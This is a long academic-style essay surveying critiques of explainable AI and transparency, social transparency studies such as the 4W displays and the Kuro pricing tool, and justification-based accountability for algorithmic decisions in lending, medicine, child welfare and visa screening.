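Some of the sharpest criticism of transparency has come from the research community that promotes it. In *Interrogating the T in FAccT*, Corbett and Denton (2023) question the place of transparency as an ideal in the field. The title refers to the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT). Kou and colleagues cite them for the view that research on transparency and interpretability has become too technical and tends not to serve the public. In *CounterFAccTual*, Gansky and Mcdonald (2022) argue that the field concentrates on designing better systems, although a system's fairness depends mostly on what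 happens once organisations use it.

Machine learning researchers often promise social benefits but support these claims only with performance figures on standard datasets. Kou and colleagues suggest that researchers should state such claims openly and defend them. Under that rule, researchers presenting a new explanation method could not say that it promotes accountability merely because it scores well on a benchmark. They would need evidence that someone had used such explanations to obtain an answer or a correction.

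Companies have their own reasons to like transparency. *"Transparency-Washing" in the Digital Age* (2021) examines initiatives by IBM, Google and Facebook, and traces the prominence of transparency in debates about regulation to the agenda of technology companies. It argues that a focus on openness about procedure diverts attention from more fundamental questions. A regulator can still use the information a company discloses, even if the company hoped to avoid regulation. The risk is greater when lawmakers accept disclosure instead of limiting what the company may do.

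Explanations can shift both work and blame. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima et al., 2022) argues that an explanation may make the people subject to a decision seem to control it, so that others hold them responsible for the result. A system that gives reasons may also look like an agent that deserves blame, which makes its developers' responsibility harder to see.

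The counterfactual from the loan example shows how this might happen. The bank tells the applicant that she will receive the loan if she increases her balance to $14,000. If she can't save that much, the refusal starts to look like her own failure, even though the bank chose the model and the cut-off. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano value this kind of advice because it helps people plan, and they could also be right, since the same advice can help the applicant and give the bank an excuse. It would take experiments to show how often observers shift blame in this way. Lima and colleagues favour binding regulation that would prevent designers from scapegoating either the algorithm or the affected person.

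### Whose knowledge an explanation expresses

The critics discussed so far assume that an explanation contains knowledge and ask what people can do with it. Stamboliev (2023), in *Proposing a Postcritical AI Literacy*, also asks who has the authority to explain AI. At present, mostly computer and data scientists have that authority. In her view, they present transparency as a neutral remedy for opaque algorithms, and this "depoliticises" it by hiding questions of power and conflicting interests.

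She thinks this has several effects. When an algorithm discriminates, experts treat it as broken and try to repair it, instead of asking why a government wanted to use it. What is hard to see inside the algorithm draws attention away from what officials choose to keep secret. Explanation also becomes a conversation among experts. She cites an account of an American defence research programme on XAI, which describes the programme's target as the end user who depends on a system's decisions or recommendations. She takes this to mean professionals, and would also include the people the decisions affect.

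Her description does not fit all of XAI. Wachter and colleagues designed counterfactuals for laypeople and knew they were making a compromise with companies. Her description fits better when a public scandal leads mainly to calls for a more explainable model. Stamboliev's main case is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. A tax authority's risk-scoring system contributed to false fraud accusations against thousands of carers, and many scholars afterwards called for explainable AI.

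Stamboliev proposes letting citizens help decide whether a public body should adopt a system, by debating it, voting on it or evaluating a test run. She bases this on a citizens' council in Berlin whose members, chosen by lot, discuss climate policy. She admits that citizens might reject a system the government wants, and she does not know who should run such a process. Her proposal would still change more than a better explanation would, because citizens could reject the system.

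Feminist scholars have an older reason to ask whose knowledge an explanation expresses. Donna Haraway, a founder of feminist science studies, argued that all knowledge is situated, meaning that people always know things from a particular social and historical position. Claiming to see from nowhere hides the position a person sees from. If she is right, an engineer who chooses which inputs an explanation mentions also chooses a point of view.

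*Emergent, not Immanent* (Morreale, Serrà and Mitsufuji, 2026) reviews how feminist researchers have applied this idea to XAI. Hancox-Li and Kumar want methods that allow more than one interpretation, and want marginalised people to take part in explaining systems where relevant. Nicenboim and colleagues would replace the search for a single correct explanation with an understanding that people and systems develop together. Klumbyte and colleagues suggest participatory and interactive methods that make questions of power explicit.

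Another feminist argument in their review, and one that is easier to check, is that explanation methods simplify the model and so can detect only the kinds of bias that their simplifications allow for. Suppose a bank's model penalises women over 50 but neither younger women nor older men. The weighted sum that LIME usually produces has no separate term for being both female and over 50. It would divide the penalty between sex and age, and a reader could miss that only older women were being treated worse. An auditor who worked with older women might have known to compare that group with others directly.

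State and Fahimi ask in *Careful Explanations* whether existing XAI methods challenge power relations or help to preserve them. Their short work-in-progress paper raises more questions than it answers, but it clearly suggests "studying up", an anthropological term for researching powerful people and institutions instead of the people under them. Most explanations of a refused loan examine the applicant's age, income and savings, whereas a researcher who studied up would examine the bank, including what it earns from its lending rules and whom it consulted about them.

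The evidence about culture is more systematic. Peters and Carman (2024), in *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*, reviewed more than 200 experiments in which people used XAI systems. Most of these studies sampled only Western populations but drew conclusions about people in general, even though psychologists have found that people in individualist and collectivist societies often explain things differently. Few researchers have tested whether current explanations work outside the West, so the review does not show that they fail there. A fairly simple remedy is to recruit participants from more countries and limit each conclusion to the kind of people who took part.

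### Whether the meaning is inside the model

Feminist and cultural critics mostly ask who takes part in explaining a system. A more radical objection is that there may be no single explanation inside the model to find. In *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025) explore this objection through what the inventors of XAI methods assumed about explanations. They compare methods that produce saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a model's output.

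The simplest of these methods calculates how much a tiny change to each pixel would change the output. Its inventors assumed that the explanation exists in the model and that mathematics can extract it. Layer-wise relevance propagation instead defines an explanation as scores that add up to approximately the output, and its inventors justified it largely by showing that the pictures looked right to people. Integrated Gradients explains an image only by comparing it with a reference image, which somebody has to choose. The three methods share much of their mathematics, so a small technical change can change what "explanation" means.

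Mattioli and colleagues want researchers to choose a method whose assumptions suit their field. For example, a medical researcher who believes in facts that exist independently of observers should be wary of a method that succeeds by matching human expectations. They also point out that explanations are almost never unique, since the same decision has arbitrarily many counterfactuals. Organisations can exploit this by using explanations to make an unfair model look fair, a practice called fairwashing.

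In *Emergent, not Immanent*, Morreale and two colleagues at Sony AI go further. They believe that mainstream XAI rests on three mistaken assumptions: that the thing to be explained is already in the model, that people can discover at least some of it, and that their tools and point of view hardly affect what they find. They take their alternative from the philosopher Karen Barad, whose theory of agential realism draws on quantum physics. In some experiments, whether particles produce a wave-like pattern depends on what the experimenter measures. Barad concludes that observer, instrument and observed thing take definite form only through their relation to one another.

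Morreale and colleagues express the contrast in symbols. In the usual picture, a tool turns the model M into a representation M′, and a person H reads the explanation E from it:

M′ = φ(M) and E = ψ(M′)

Some researchers treat the tool as a clear lens, so that φ changes nothing important. Others treat it as an imperfect mirror but still assume that something definite lies behind the reflection. In the alternative picture, each interpretation δᵢ depends jointly on the model, a particular tool Aᵢ, a particular person Hᵢ and a context Cᵢ:

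δᵢ = D(M, Aᵢ, Hᵢ, Cᵢ)

An explanation then comes from comparing several of these interpretations to see where they agree and conflict. The symbols only show what depends on what, and nobody could use them to calculate an explanation because the paper does not specify how D works.

Their best evidence comes from research on the internal workings of language models. Researchers found features, patterns of internal activity that respond to particular content, and grouped several of them under the label "Michael Jordan". Some of these features responded more strongly to Indiana Jones, Michael Jackson or air conditioners than to the basketball player, which suggests that the label came partly from the researchers. But an optimist could answer that they chose a bad label and that a better one might exist.

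The theory also creates a problem for accountability, because if the model contains no explanation independent of the observer, it is harder to see how a regulator could call a bank's explanation false. Some claims about a model do not seem to depend on interpretation. For example, anyone allowed to run the bank's model can check whether it accepts the same applicant with a balance of $14,000. Morreale and colleagues' argument is stronger for the choices people make, such as mentioning her balance and not her income, and judging that this is a good enough answer. They also allow that an interpretation becomes more credible when different methods repeatedly lead to it, and a regulator could test whether they do.

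To show what would change in practice, they imagine an interface for a system that generates music from written descriptions. A developer wants to know what the system has learned about "sacred" music, so she asks it for a string quartet for a sacred ceremony. She then changes "sacred" to "religious", or mutes the training tracks from one region, and asks different users to describe how the music changes. She might find that the system associates sacredness with organs and choirs only when the training catalogue includes music from a particular region. In another example, the interface searches for passages where different tools give different answers about which instrument has the melody, and shows those answers to a musician.

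A bank that followed this approach would give the applicant several explanations and say what each one left out. That might protect her from a single explanation chosen to suit the bank, but it could also leave her with less to argue against, since an appeal body usually wants a definite reason. Morreale and colleagues seem to have had exploration in mind more than disputes. Their ethical proposal, that people who build explanations should be accountable for the people and things they leave out, is more useful to her. They also note that visibility does little for people without the power to make claims or seek remedies.

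### The demand for tests and the need for disclosure

Engineers have a fair complaint that much of this work tells them what is wrong but gives them little they can use or test. *Four Years of FAccT* (2022) surveyed the conference's community and found that many participants complained of unconstructive criticism. One participant described a divide between those who value gradual progress and those who think only revolutionary change counts.

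The critics' own papers partly support the complaint. Morreale and colleagues say they have not tested their approach in use or turned it into guidelines. Stamboliev acknowledges that her ideal form of AI literacy does not yet exist. Kemper and Kolkman end by calling for studies of when transparency produces good results, and say that sound guidelines can come only after such research. An engineer could reasonably keep using SHAP while she waits for those guidelines, since its limits are at least well described.

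Researchers could test some of the critical claims by comparing agencies, without much new theory. If Kemper and Kolkman are right, publishing a model should lead to more corrections when an agency also pays outside reviewers than when it only publishes. If boyd is right, disclosure should achieve more where the law already defines unfair treatment. By contrast, it is hard to imagine a result that would refute the claim that no explanation exists apart from its observers.

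There is also the political reply that power becomes harder to challenge when nobody can see how the powerful use AI. Most critics accept this. Stamboliev says explaining the main decision points to Dutch officials might have stopped the benefits system earlier, although she calls this speculation and doubts it would have changed much for the families. She also wants journalists, activists and researchers to work together, and they can't do much without information.

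Bloch-Wehba (2021), in *Transparency's AI Problem*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, shows how little of this information the public may have. Government agencies often buy automated systems in secret or with limited public oversight. American public records laws do not directly reach the private companies that supply these systems, so the companies hold most of the important information about how the technology works and its effects. A system that any expert could understand can still be legally and politically opaque. Bloch-Wehba criticises transparency law for depending on requests after the fact and for giving way to private interests, but she proposes reorienting it, so her argument gives little support to companies that would rather disclose nothing.

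Critics can therefore answer that they want different disclosures, made to people who can act on them. They would ask for the contract, the system's purpose and its trial results before feature scores. Stamboliev gives the example of the Austrian employment service, which planned to use an algorithm to help recommend training and jobs. The test phase showed that the algorithm disadvantaged women and people over 50, and she credits protest by the media, campaigners and researchers with preventing its introduction. This supports the case for disclosure, because the opponents needed to know something about how the algorithm treated people, but they did not need an explanation of each jobseeker's score.

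Timing may have mattered as much as content, because it is easier to stop a system before officials and jobseekers depend on it. Ananny and Crawford cite an American precedent, the National Environmental Policy Act, which lets the public take part while an agency is still forming its plans, not only after it has acted. A welfare office that followed this rule would have to describe a proposed algorithm and hear objections before signing the contract.

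## Explaining the organisation around the model

Ananny and Crawford advise looking across a system instead of inside it, but software designers still have to decide what to put on the screen. Some researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, have tried to solve this problem. They accept much of the criticism of XAI but keep explanation as a goal. They define an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and the answer may lie in what colleagues did with a model's earlier outputs, or in the society that produced its data. Much of this work comes from Upol Ehsan and Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology and their co-authors.

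### Explainable to whom

Ehsan and Riedl (2020) argue in *Human-centered Explainable AI* that designers need to know who will receive an explanation before they can design it. They use critical technical practice, a method from the AI researcher Phil Agre, which has four steps: identify a field's assumptions, notice what they leave out, make that central, and build technology around it. XAI researchers mostly assume that explainability is a property of the model. This assumption leaves out the people who use the model and the colleagues they answer to, so applying Agre's method would mean designing for both groups.

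Ehsan and Riedl give the example of a large American hospital where an AI system decides the order in which radiologists read their cases. A bad ordering could leave an emergency patient waiting. Designers usually want explanations that lead users to trust the system, but Ehsan and Riedl ask whether radiologists might sometimes need explanations that encourage doubt and let them record disagreement. They leave open how to evaluate such a design.

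They had tested something much simpler. In the video game Frogger, the player steers a frog through traffic and across a river. Sixty people played it and explained their moves aloud, and a neural network learned from more than 2,000 of these remarks to produce similar ones for an AI player. Viewers tended to prefer the more detailed remarks, which could mention parts of the screen that the AI player did not use. The researchers had knowingly given up some accuracy to get fast, readable explanations. That may be harmless in a game, but a court would object to a bank that explained a refusal by facts its model never used.

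### Who did what, when and why

The group's best-known proposal is social transparency, which means showing who did what with an AI output, when and why, alongside the output. Ehsan, Liao and colleagues developed it in *Expanding Explainability* (2021) through workshops with 21 people from eight technology companies. The participants came up with the four questions of who, what, when and why, and named them the "4W".

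The researchers then built a mock-up of a sales tool in which an AI recommends that a salesperson quote a client $100 for security software. The screen first gives a conventional explanation, listing factors such as the cost of the product and the sales quota. It then summarises how many colleagues received the same recommendation and how many sold at that price. Finally, it shows what three of those colleagues did. One of them, a director named Jess, sold below cost during the pandemic to keep a customer. Even if the conventional explanation is correct about why the model recommended $100, the client could still reject that price because of a budget crisis that the model did not take into account.

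The researchers interviewed 29 people from six companies, eight of them sellers. Most of the others designed or used AI systems in cybersecurity and healthcare. Each person played the salesperson and gave a price and a level of confidence before and after seeing the social information. Afterwards, 26 of them lowered their price. The average price fell from $110.70 to $73.80, and average confidence rose from 6.4 to 8.3 out of 10. The participants also ranked the four kinds of information, with 1 as the most important.

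| Question | What the display showed | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| What? | Whether the colleague accepted the AI's price, and whether the sale succeeded | 1.90 |
| Why? | A short comment by the colleague | 1.97 |
| Who? | Name, photograph and job title | 3.03 |
| When? | The date of the decision | 3.10 |

These figures show that people used the comments, but not that they made better decisions. The client was fictional, so there was no right price, and the researchers wrote the comments themselves. No comparison group saw different comments or only a longer technical explanation. The researchers describe their findings as "formative instead of evaluative". Ehsan and Riedl (2024) are less careful in *Explainable AI Reloaded*, where they report that the study found social transparency helped people calibrate their trust in the AI.

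The interviews are more informative about accountability. Most participants had to use AI at work, and rejecting its advice often meant writing a report and waiting for a manual review. One security analyst said that knowing of even one colleague who had done something similar made rejecting the advice less frightening, because it "distributes the risk". A record of past disagreement helps such employees disagree with the AI. It can also pass on bad habits. Another analyst said the comments showed what the company valued and what he or she could "get away with".

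Social transparency also comes closer than LIME or SHAP to providing the information Bovens's forum wants, because it records people's conduct. In the loan example, a 4W record might show that loan officers regularly overruled the model for seasonal workers, but that nobody did so for the applicant. Ehsan and colleagues suggest that auditors and regulators could use such records, though they designed the display for decision-makers.

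### A sales tool that few sellers used

A later project, *Charting the Sociotechnical Gap in Explainable AI* (Ehsan, Saha and colleagues, 2023), tried social transparency in a real company. Its title borrows a term from the computer scientist Mark Ackerman, who defined the sociotechnical gap as the divide between what people need a system to support socially and what engineers can make it support. He did not expect anyone to close the gap permanently, because social life changes faster than software. The paper therefore offers a framework for mapping it, with three technical headings (data, model and explanations) and three social ones (trust, values and what people can do with an explanation). Under each heading, a project team works through a few starter questions, many of them from documentation that companies already use.

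The main case is a large technology company that spent $5 million on Kuro (a pseudonym), an AI system that recommends prices for deals usually worth between $500,000 and $2 million. Kuro was 90% accurate and displayed its confidence and the three most important features behind each price. Yet only 10% of the sellers used it, and only 2% of those found it useful.

The technical half of the map was incomplete because outside vendors had supplied parts of the model and would not disclose some of its workings. The social half was more informative. Junior sellers thought of Kuro as "godlike" and felt unable to disagree with it, so they avoided it altogether. Senior sellers thought they knew better. Overruling a price triggered audits and escalations, and many sellers suspected that the technical staff wanted to automate their jobs. When sellers were unsure about a price, they asked a colleague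 in person.

The researchers asked sellers to record borderline recommendations in a shared spreadsheet, along with what they did and a reason no longer than a tweet. The spreadsheet had more than 400 entries within a week, and the share of sellers using Kuro rose to 42%. When the company built the same information into Kuro, that share reached 87%.

This is the strongest evidence for social transparency, because employees chose to use it in their actual work. But the paper describes no comparison group, and a researcher had spent a year working on the problem with the company, which could have raised interest by itself. The paper also measures only how many sellers used Kuro. High use may satisfy a company that has spent $5 million on a tool, but it would not satisfy a regulator, because it does not show whether sellers set better prices or rejected bad advice more often.

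Although the researchers set out to include the people around the model, they first consulted those who built and managed it. The framework's six headings came out of two workshops of 28 people each, including engineers, product managers and vice-presidents. The job titles listed for the workshops don't include any sellers, but the researchers interviewed sellers later.

The second case is a prototype that analysed the Facebook posts of consenting psychiatric patients to help clinicians follow their condition. The clinicians worried they would be liable if the tool showed a patient getting worse and they could not act. They also thought patients might censor their posts once they knew who was reading them. The researchers suggest showing each clinician how the others have used the tool's findings, but this remains a proposal.

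### Harm without intent to deceive

More information can also mislead people unintentionally. *Explainability Pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2021) defines such pitfalls as unintended harmful effects of explanations, which may lead users to act against their own interests or rely too much on a certain kind of explanation. Dark patterns, by contrast, trick users on purpose. In the paper's example, a robot "explained" its moves by displaying unlabelled numbers, and people with and without a background in AI took the numbers as a sign of intelligence.

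The concept of a pitfall is useful for accountability because, unlike fairwashing, it covers harm that an honest designer can cause. An investigator who looks only for deception will miss such harm. Pitfalls may also appear only after people start using an explanation, so a company cannot rule them out by checking that the explanation is accurate. Ehsan and Riedl say that lack of intent does not excuse designers, who should look for pitfalls in advance. A company that learns of a pitfall and keeps it because it raises sales has turned it into a dark pattern.

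They propose more research with varied users, training for designers and users, and "seamful" design, which deliberately reveals some of a system's limits. For example, a map of where the wireless signal fails in a house helps people avoid those spots. A seamful lending tool might warn the loan officer that the model has seen few applicants with seasonal incomes. The researchers have not shown that these measures prevent pitfalls, and a warning could also have unintended effects.

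### Causes outside the organisation

Colleagues' comments may explain how a company uses a model but not why the model's data look the way they do. Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Beyond Model Interpretability*, propose socio-structural explanations, which attribute a model's output partly to the social structure around it. Following the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, they include institutional rules, routines, resources and physical surroundings in that structure.

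They illustrate the idea with a teacher who decides in advance to give one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary gets the A because her paper is the best and because the rule allows only one. The obvious explanation, that she wrote an original and thoughtful paper, is incomplete. Several students may have done that, and without the rule they could all have received an A.

In their medical example, an algorithm predicts which patients will have to return to hospital, and it underestimates the risk for some racial groups. A feature attribution might correctly list the patient's healthcare costs over the past year as important. If members of a group have long been unable to afford care, their low costs may mean that they are ill and untreated, but a reader could easily take those costs as a sign of good health. The attribution describes the model accurately but omits the group's lack of access to care, which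 is why the prediction is wrong.

An auditor can use this to check whether equally sick patients from different groups receive different scores. It is less useful to one patient, since a pattern in a population does not tell her whether her own costs are low because she is healthy or because she could not pay. It could also weaken accountability if a hospital blames history and treats the error as nobody's fault. A forum would have to ask who decided to use cost data and whether anyone tested the result. Smart and Kasirzadeh make a philosophical argument and do not test whether clinicians or patients would understand such explanations or use them well.

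### Patients and citizens

Later proposals pay more attention to the people a decision affects. Dhar and colleagues suggest that designers ask who needs an explanation, what it should cover and how to deliver it, and consider at each step whom their choice leaves out. In their hypothetical example, a hospital wants to explain a heart patient's predicted risk of returning within 30 days. The designers choose the clinician as the recipient, SHAP as the method, and a bar chart with a written summary as the format. Dhar and colleagues then point out that choosing the clinician may already have excluded the patient.

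Their example also shows how easily an explanation can change when someone puts it into words. The chart lists a recent emergency admission, low sodium and high blood pressure as the main factors, but the summary replaces high blood pressure with "multiple prior readmissions". A busy clinician might not notice the change, and a patient who saw only the summary could not. The framework recommends audit trails and a way for clinicians to report misleading explanations, which might catch such errors. It leaves testing with real users to future work.

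*Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) begins with citizens instead of professionals. Civic AI is AI that helps provide public services, for example by deciding on benefits or issuing parking fines. The paper calls transparency meaningful when an organisation can produce it, it relates to people's lived experience, and people can act on it. The last condition is especially hard to meet in public services, because a benefit claimant cannot switch to another provider.

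By this standard, few individuals can make good use of a freedom of information request, but a committed citizens' group may be able to. An explanation written for doctors helps patients only indirectly, through better care.

Murray-Rust and colleagues discuss designs such as a welfare system that tells a claimant which facts led to a refusal and starts a new assessment if she answers that one of them is wrong. She might also choose a human officer from the start, even if that takes longer. These designs connect the explanation directly to a way of challenging the decision, which most XAI methods do not provide. A project in Finland asked residents what they would need to trust a public AI service, and its design guidelines included their requests for human review and a choice about the use of their data. This shows that residents can influence a design, but the wider framework is conceptual,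 and the paper does not test it with citizens.

They also discuss ways for people to contest a decision without fully understanding how the system reached it. They admit that officials often invite the public to take part without giving it real power, and that seeking consensus can hide conflict.

### Whom the added context serves

Most of the people who tried the displays in the studies of social transparency were professionals, and no loan applicant, patient or benefit claimant used a 4W record to challenge a decision. Affected people could plausibly still benefit when an official feels free to reject bad advice, and this may matter more to an applicant than any document she receives. But she cannot tell whether an official did this in her case, and the official is equally free to reject a score that favours her. If the bank told her how often its staff overruled the model in similar cases,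 she would have some evidence for an appeal.

The approach also depends on cooperative organisations. Ehsan and Riedl acknowledge that it needs support at several levels of an organisation, and Kuro's owner recruited a researcher because it wanted its sellers to use the product. An employer with something to hide would be less welcoming. One willing company may not be enough either, since the vendors refused to share parts of Kuro's model. A regulator could require a bank to log when its staff accept or overrule a model, as it already requires other records, and could inspect the log without being invited. But compulsory logging might change what staff write, because a loan officer who expects a regulator to read her comment has good reason to make it safe and uninformative.

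Ehsan and Riedl think the case for social transparency has grown stronger with large language models, because most users could do nothing with a commercial model's internals even if they had access. The 4W can accompany any output, however opaque the model. This works best in a workplace where people face similar decisions and can see the results. The schoolboy in their opening story, who wants to use ChatGPT for his homework, has no colleagues' records to consult. For people like him, they suggest a program that breaks a question into smaller ones whose answers are easier to check.

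The most troubling objections came from participants in the 2021 study. The analyst who most valued the 4W for audits also warned of a "dark side" in organisations that like to watch their employees. Others feared that managers would press them to share their past performance. Some expected people to copy senior colleagues without thinking, and one doubted that busy cancer doctors would write comments for free.

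Ehsan and colleagues report several suggestions for reducing these risks, such as replacing names with job titles, showing only totals, or letting each team decide what to share. Participants ranked what happened and why well above who was involved, so leaving out names would remove fairly little of what they valued. Holding an individual employee to account would be harder, but the bank usually owes the applicant the answer. A regulator can ask why a third of a bank's loan officers overrule its model without knowing their names.

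It also matters who is watching whom. Murray-Rust and colleagues describe Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online market for small paid tasks, which gave workers no way to share information about the people who hired them. Turkopticon, a separate website, let workers report on employers and warn one another about bad ones. Like the 4W, it recorded who did what, but the workers were watching the employers.

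## Justifying the system instead of explaining the model

Colleagues' records and social context can explain a lot about a refused loan, but they don't settle whether the bank should be using its model at all. For that, the bank would have to defend its own choices, such as what it wanted the model to predict and which mistakes it was willing to make. Several lawyers and political theorists think accountability depends more on this kind of defence, which they call a justification, than on knowing what caused an output. Pamuk uses Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer's definition, in which a justification defends an outcome by reference to a moral, political or legal standard. If an applicant's low balance explains a refusal, the bank must still show why a low balance is a good enough reason to refuse.

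### Rules people can read but not make sense of

Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, separate two problems that critics of AI often treat as one. A model is inscrutable when its rules are so numerous, complex and interdependent that nobody can work through them. Their test is whether a person can simulate the model, that is, predict in her head what it will do with a given input. Simulation is easiest when the model has few variables and the output moves steadily in one direction as each variable increases. It is harder when the output both rises and falls as an input grows, or jumps after a tiny change in an input.

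A model is nonintuitive when people can read its rule but cannot see why it should hold. The legal scholar Pauline Kim cites a study in which employees who had installed a web browser other than the one that came with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. An employer who hired on this basis could state the rule in one sentence, and a rejected applicant would understand it but still not see why her browser was a reason to reject her. XAI methods and disclosure laws deal almost entirely with inscrutability, and this rule is not inscrutable. Requiring models to rely on causes instead of correlations would not necessarily help either, because the causes of human behaviour can be just as strange.

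People usually rely on intuition to get from an explanation to a judgement. Rich Caruana and colleagues trained a model to predict complications from pneumonia, and it associated asthma with a lower risk of death. This pattern was in the records because asthma patients monitor their breathing and so had come to hospital earlier, and staff had treated them more urgently. Anyone who knew a little medicine could see that asthma does not protect people from pneumonia. But Selbst and Barocas point out that if the model had linked skin cancer to a lower risk instead, a doctor would not have known whether the link was an error or a discovery.

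Intuition can also produce a convincing story for almost anything. The inventors of LIME found that a program for telling wolves from huskies relied on snow in the background, and it seems obvious that wolves live in snowier places. While writing their article, Selbst and Barocas disagreed about which animal had appeared in the snow and had to look it up. They concluded that the story would have been equally convincing if it had been the huskies.

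Kim and some other lawyers would forbid an employer to use a rule that disadvantages a protected group if nobody can make sense of the rule. Selbst and Barocas worry that this could hurt the group. They imagine Black applicants suing a lender whose model uses social media data and rejects them more often than others. When the court asks what social media has to do with repaying a loan, the lender's engineer can only answer that the two are correlated, and the lender loses. A court that looked only at the rule would miss her team's records, which might show that adding the social media data had narrowed the racial gap.

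Their remedy is documentation, either in a public impact statement or in private files that a court or regulator can open. The documents should record the developers' values and constraints, how these shaped the model, and how its output affects final decisions. For example, one lender may train its model to predict profit and another to predict default. A credit union might send everyone with a predicted default risk between 40% and 60% to a loan officer, while another lender refuses everyone above 50%. A predatory lender could use an accurate prediction to find borrowers in poor areas to overcharge, and people can object to that practice without knowing anything about the model.

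Selbst and Barocas concede that some models will remain hard to judge even with good documentation. They write mainly about how courts and regulators could evaluate a system, and leave open what role the public should have.

### Who gains power from an explanation

Pamuk gives priority to the public, asking what each kind of explanation allows citizens to do and who else it empowers.

A correct counterfactual gives a person power to get what she wants, but it also gives the state power over her because she has to take the advice on trust. Pamuk imagines a child-protection agency that uses counterfactuals to tell parents how to get their child back, such as by keeping appointments, entering treatment, stopping drinking or moving house. The parents could not judge whether the advice made sense, but they could hardly ignore it with their child at stake. Since most decisions have several possible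 counterfactuals, whoever chooses among them influences how the family lives.

Human caseworkers give such instructions too, but Pamuk thinks automation makes the problem worse. Parents can argue with a caseworker, and her advice is more likely to make sense to them. When people follow an algorithm's advice, they also make its predictions more accurate, which makes the system harder to reform. An agency could avoid some of this by keeping caseworkers available to discuss the software's recommendations.

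Disclosing how the model works mostly empowers experts. Government officials often do not understand the systems they use, so they hire people to interpret them, in many cases from the company that built the system. These experts decide which parts of a complex model a simplified account should preserve and what counts as bias. They are unelected, and their employer has its own interests. Pamuk accepts that disclosure can reveal faults and is better than complete secrecy, but she objects that it gives the public a second group to hold to account.

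Pamuk concludes that the officials who buy and use a system should justify it to the public. She describes this kind of accountability using a distinction from the philosopher Jeremy Waldron. In forensic accountability, someone such as a judge checks conduct against existing norms. In agent-centred accountability, an agent answers to the people she acts for, and they decide what standard to apply. Pamuk thinks AI systems in government need the second kind because they shift benefits and burdens between groups, much as a new budget does, so a system that complies with every existing law may still need a political defence.

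Pamuk disagrees with Reuben Binns, whose *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (2018) also asks which accounts of an algorithm people should accept as valid. As she reads him, organisations must appeal to values that nobody could reasonably reject. She objects that citizens then only receive justifications and have no part in deciding which are good enough. In her version a minister may give openly partisan reasons, and opponents may attack them in parliament, at a public hearing or in the street.

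### Five things to justify in Allegheny County

Pamuk lists five aspects of a decision that officials could justify. The table illustrates them with questions about the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which a Pennsylvania county uses to help decide which child welfare reports to investigate.

| What officials could justify | A question for Allegheny County |
|---|---|
| The individual decision | Why was it right to investigate this family? |
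| The decision rule | Why should jail records affect a child's score? |
| The goal the system optimises | Is it worse to miss a child in danger or to investigate a safe family, and by how much? |
| The training and how well it worked | Whose records did the developers use, and how often is the score wrong? |
| The effects on society | Which families does the county now investigate more often than before? |

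Counterfactuals and model transparency mostly deal with the first two rows, and Pamuk wants officials to concentrate on the other three. She responds to the problem of nonintuitive rules in the same way. The county may never be able to explain why a particular combination of records predicts harm, but it can explain why it wanted the prediction, which mistakes it tried hardest to avoid and who has been harmed as a result.

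The tool gives a risk score to each child reported to the county. It draws on records from the courts, the jail, juvenile probation, and services for homelessness, disability, behavioural health and child welfare. Call screeners consider the score alongside their own judgement when deciding whether to send an investigator. The county has been remarkably open about the tool. It published much of its data and information about its methods, sought outside evaluations and an ethics study, and let a researcher observe the screening centre.

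Researchers disagree about whether the tool discriminates. Its designers reported that it had reduced racial bias, and an evaluation commissioned by the county found no significant racial bias. Other researchers found racial disparities in the tool's predictions and concluded that screeners had reduced these disparities only because they mistrusted the tool. The political scientist Virginia Eubanks argued that it discriminates against the poor and against families already known to the child welfare system. According to Pamuk, county officials have not defended their goals in a public forum that could reach the families most affected. The designers say the tool increases accuracy and equity, goals that hardly anyone opposes, but they have not publicly justified the trade-offs they made.

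The case supports only part of her argument. Some of the dispute is factual, and a public hearing could not establish whether the software or the screeners had narrowed a racial gap. The county's openness also gave outsiders much more information to use in their arguments. But no evaluation can settle whether it is fair to choose homes for inspection based on records from public services, which poorer families tend to use more. Officials could defend that choice in plain language, and residents could reject it without knowing any statistics.

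Pamuk's one example of system-level justifications working as she hopes is the case of the algorithm that graded British A-level students during the pandemic. She admits that success elsewhere would depend on an engaged public and real ways to punish officials.

### When the people affected are not citizens

In March 2025 the US State Department announced a policy called "Catch and Revoke". An AI tool would review foreign students' social media accounts for support of Hamas or other designated terrorist groups, and the department would revoke the visas of the students the tool flagged. News outlets reported 1,400 revocations in the first month and a half. The government did not show the students any evidence or explain how officials were using the tool.

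Pamuk considers what each kind of explanation would have added. A counterfactual might tell a student that she would have kept her visa if she had not posted the phrase "from the river to the sea". Other students would learn what to avoid, and the government would gain more control over what they wrote. A list of the phrases that most influenced the model's output might include verses from the Quran. That would make people suspect bias, but experts would still have to work out what the list meant.

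She would instead ask how officials defined a "terrorist" or "antisemitic" post, whose posts the developers used as examples, and whether the tool affects some nationalities more than others. She would also ask how the government weighs wrongly revoking a visa against missing an actual sympathiser. Such questions would help the public challenge the policy itself, including its effects on free speech and universities.

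They also expose a difficulty in her theory. She describes citizens as the people in whose name officials act, and these students are not citizens. If the government answered every question truthfully and a majority of voters approved, the students would need allies among the voters, or courts willing to enforce rights that a majority cannot set aside. Pamuk does say that political accountability supplements challenges in court, but for a student about to lose her visa, the court probably matters more.

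### Whether the reasons have to make sense

Cary Coglianese and David Lehr (2019), whom Pamuk quotes, say that an intuitive relationship between inputs and decision is "not at all required" when American agencies use algorithms. Pamuk accepts that this may be true under existing law. But she questions whether a lawful decision is accountable enough in a democracy, which their legal argument does not settle.

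London argues that accuracy should come first in medicine, where doctors often lack causal knowledge anyway. His view is harder to dismiss because it concerns what patients should want. In *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, Robbins (2025) cites him to support a similar argument about outputs that people can check. If software classifies a mole as cancerous, a biopsy will show whether the classification is right. The patient then gains very little from learning that the software reacted to a pattern at the mole's edge.

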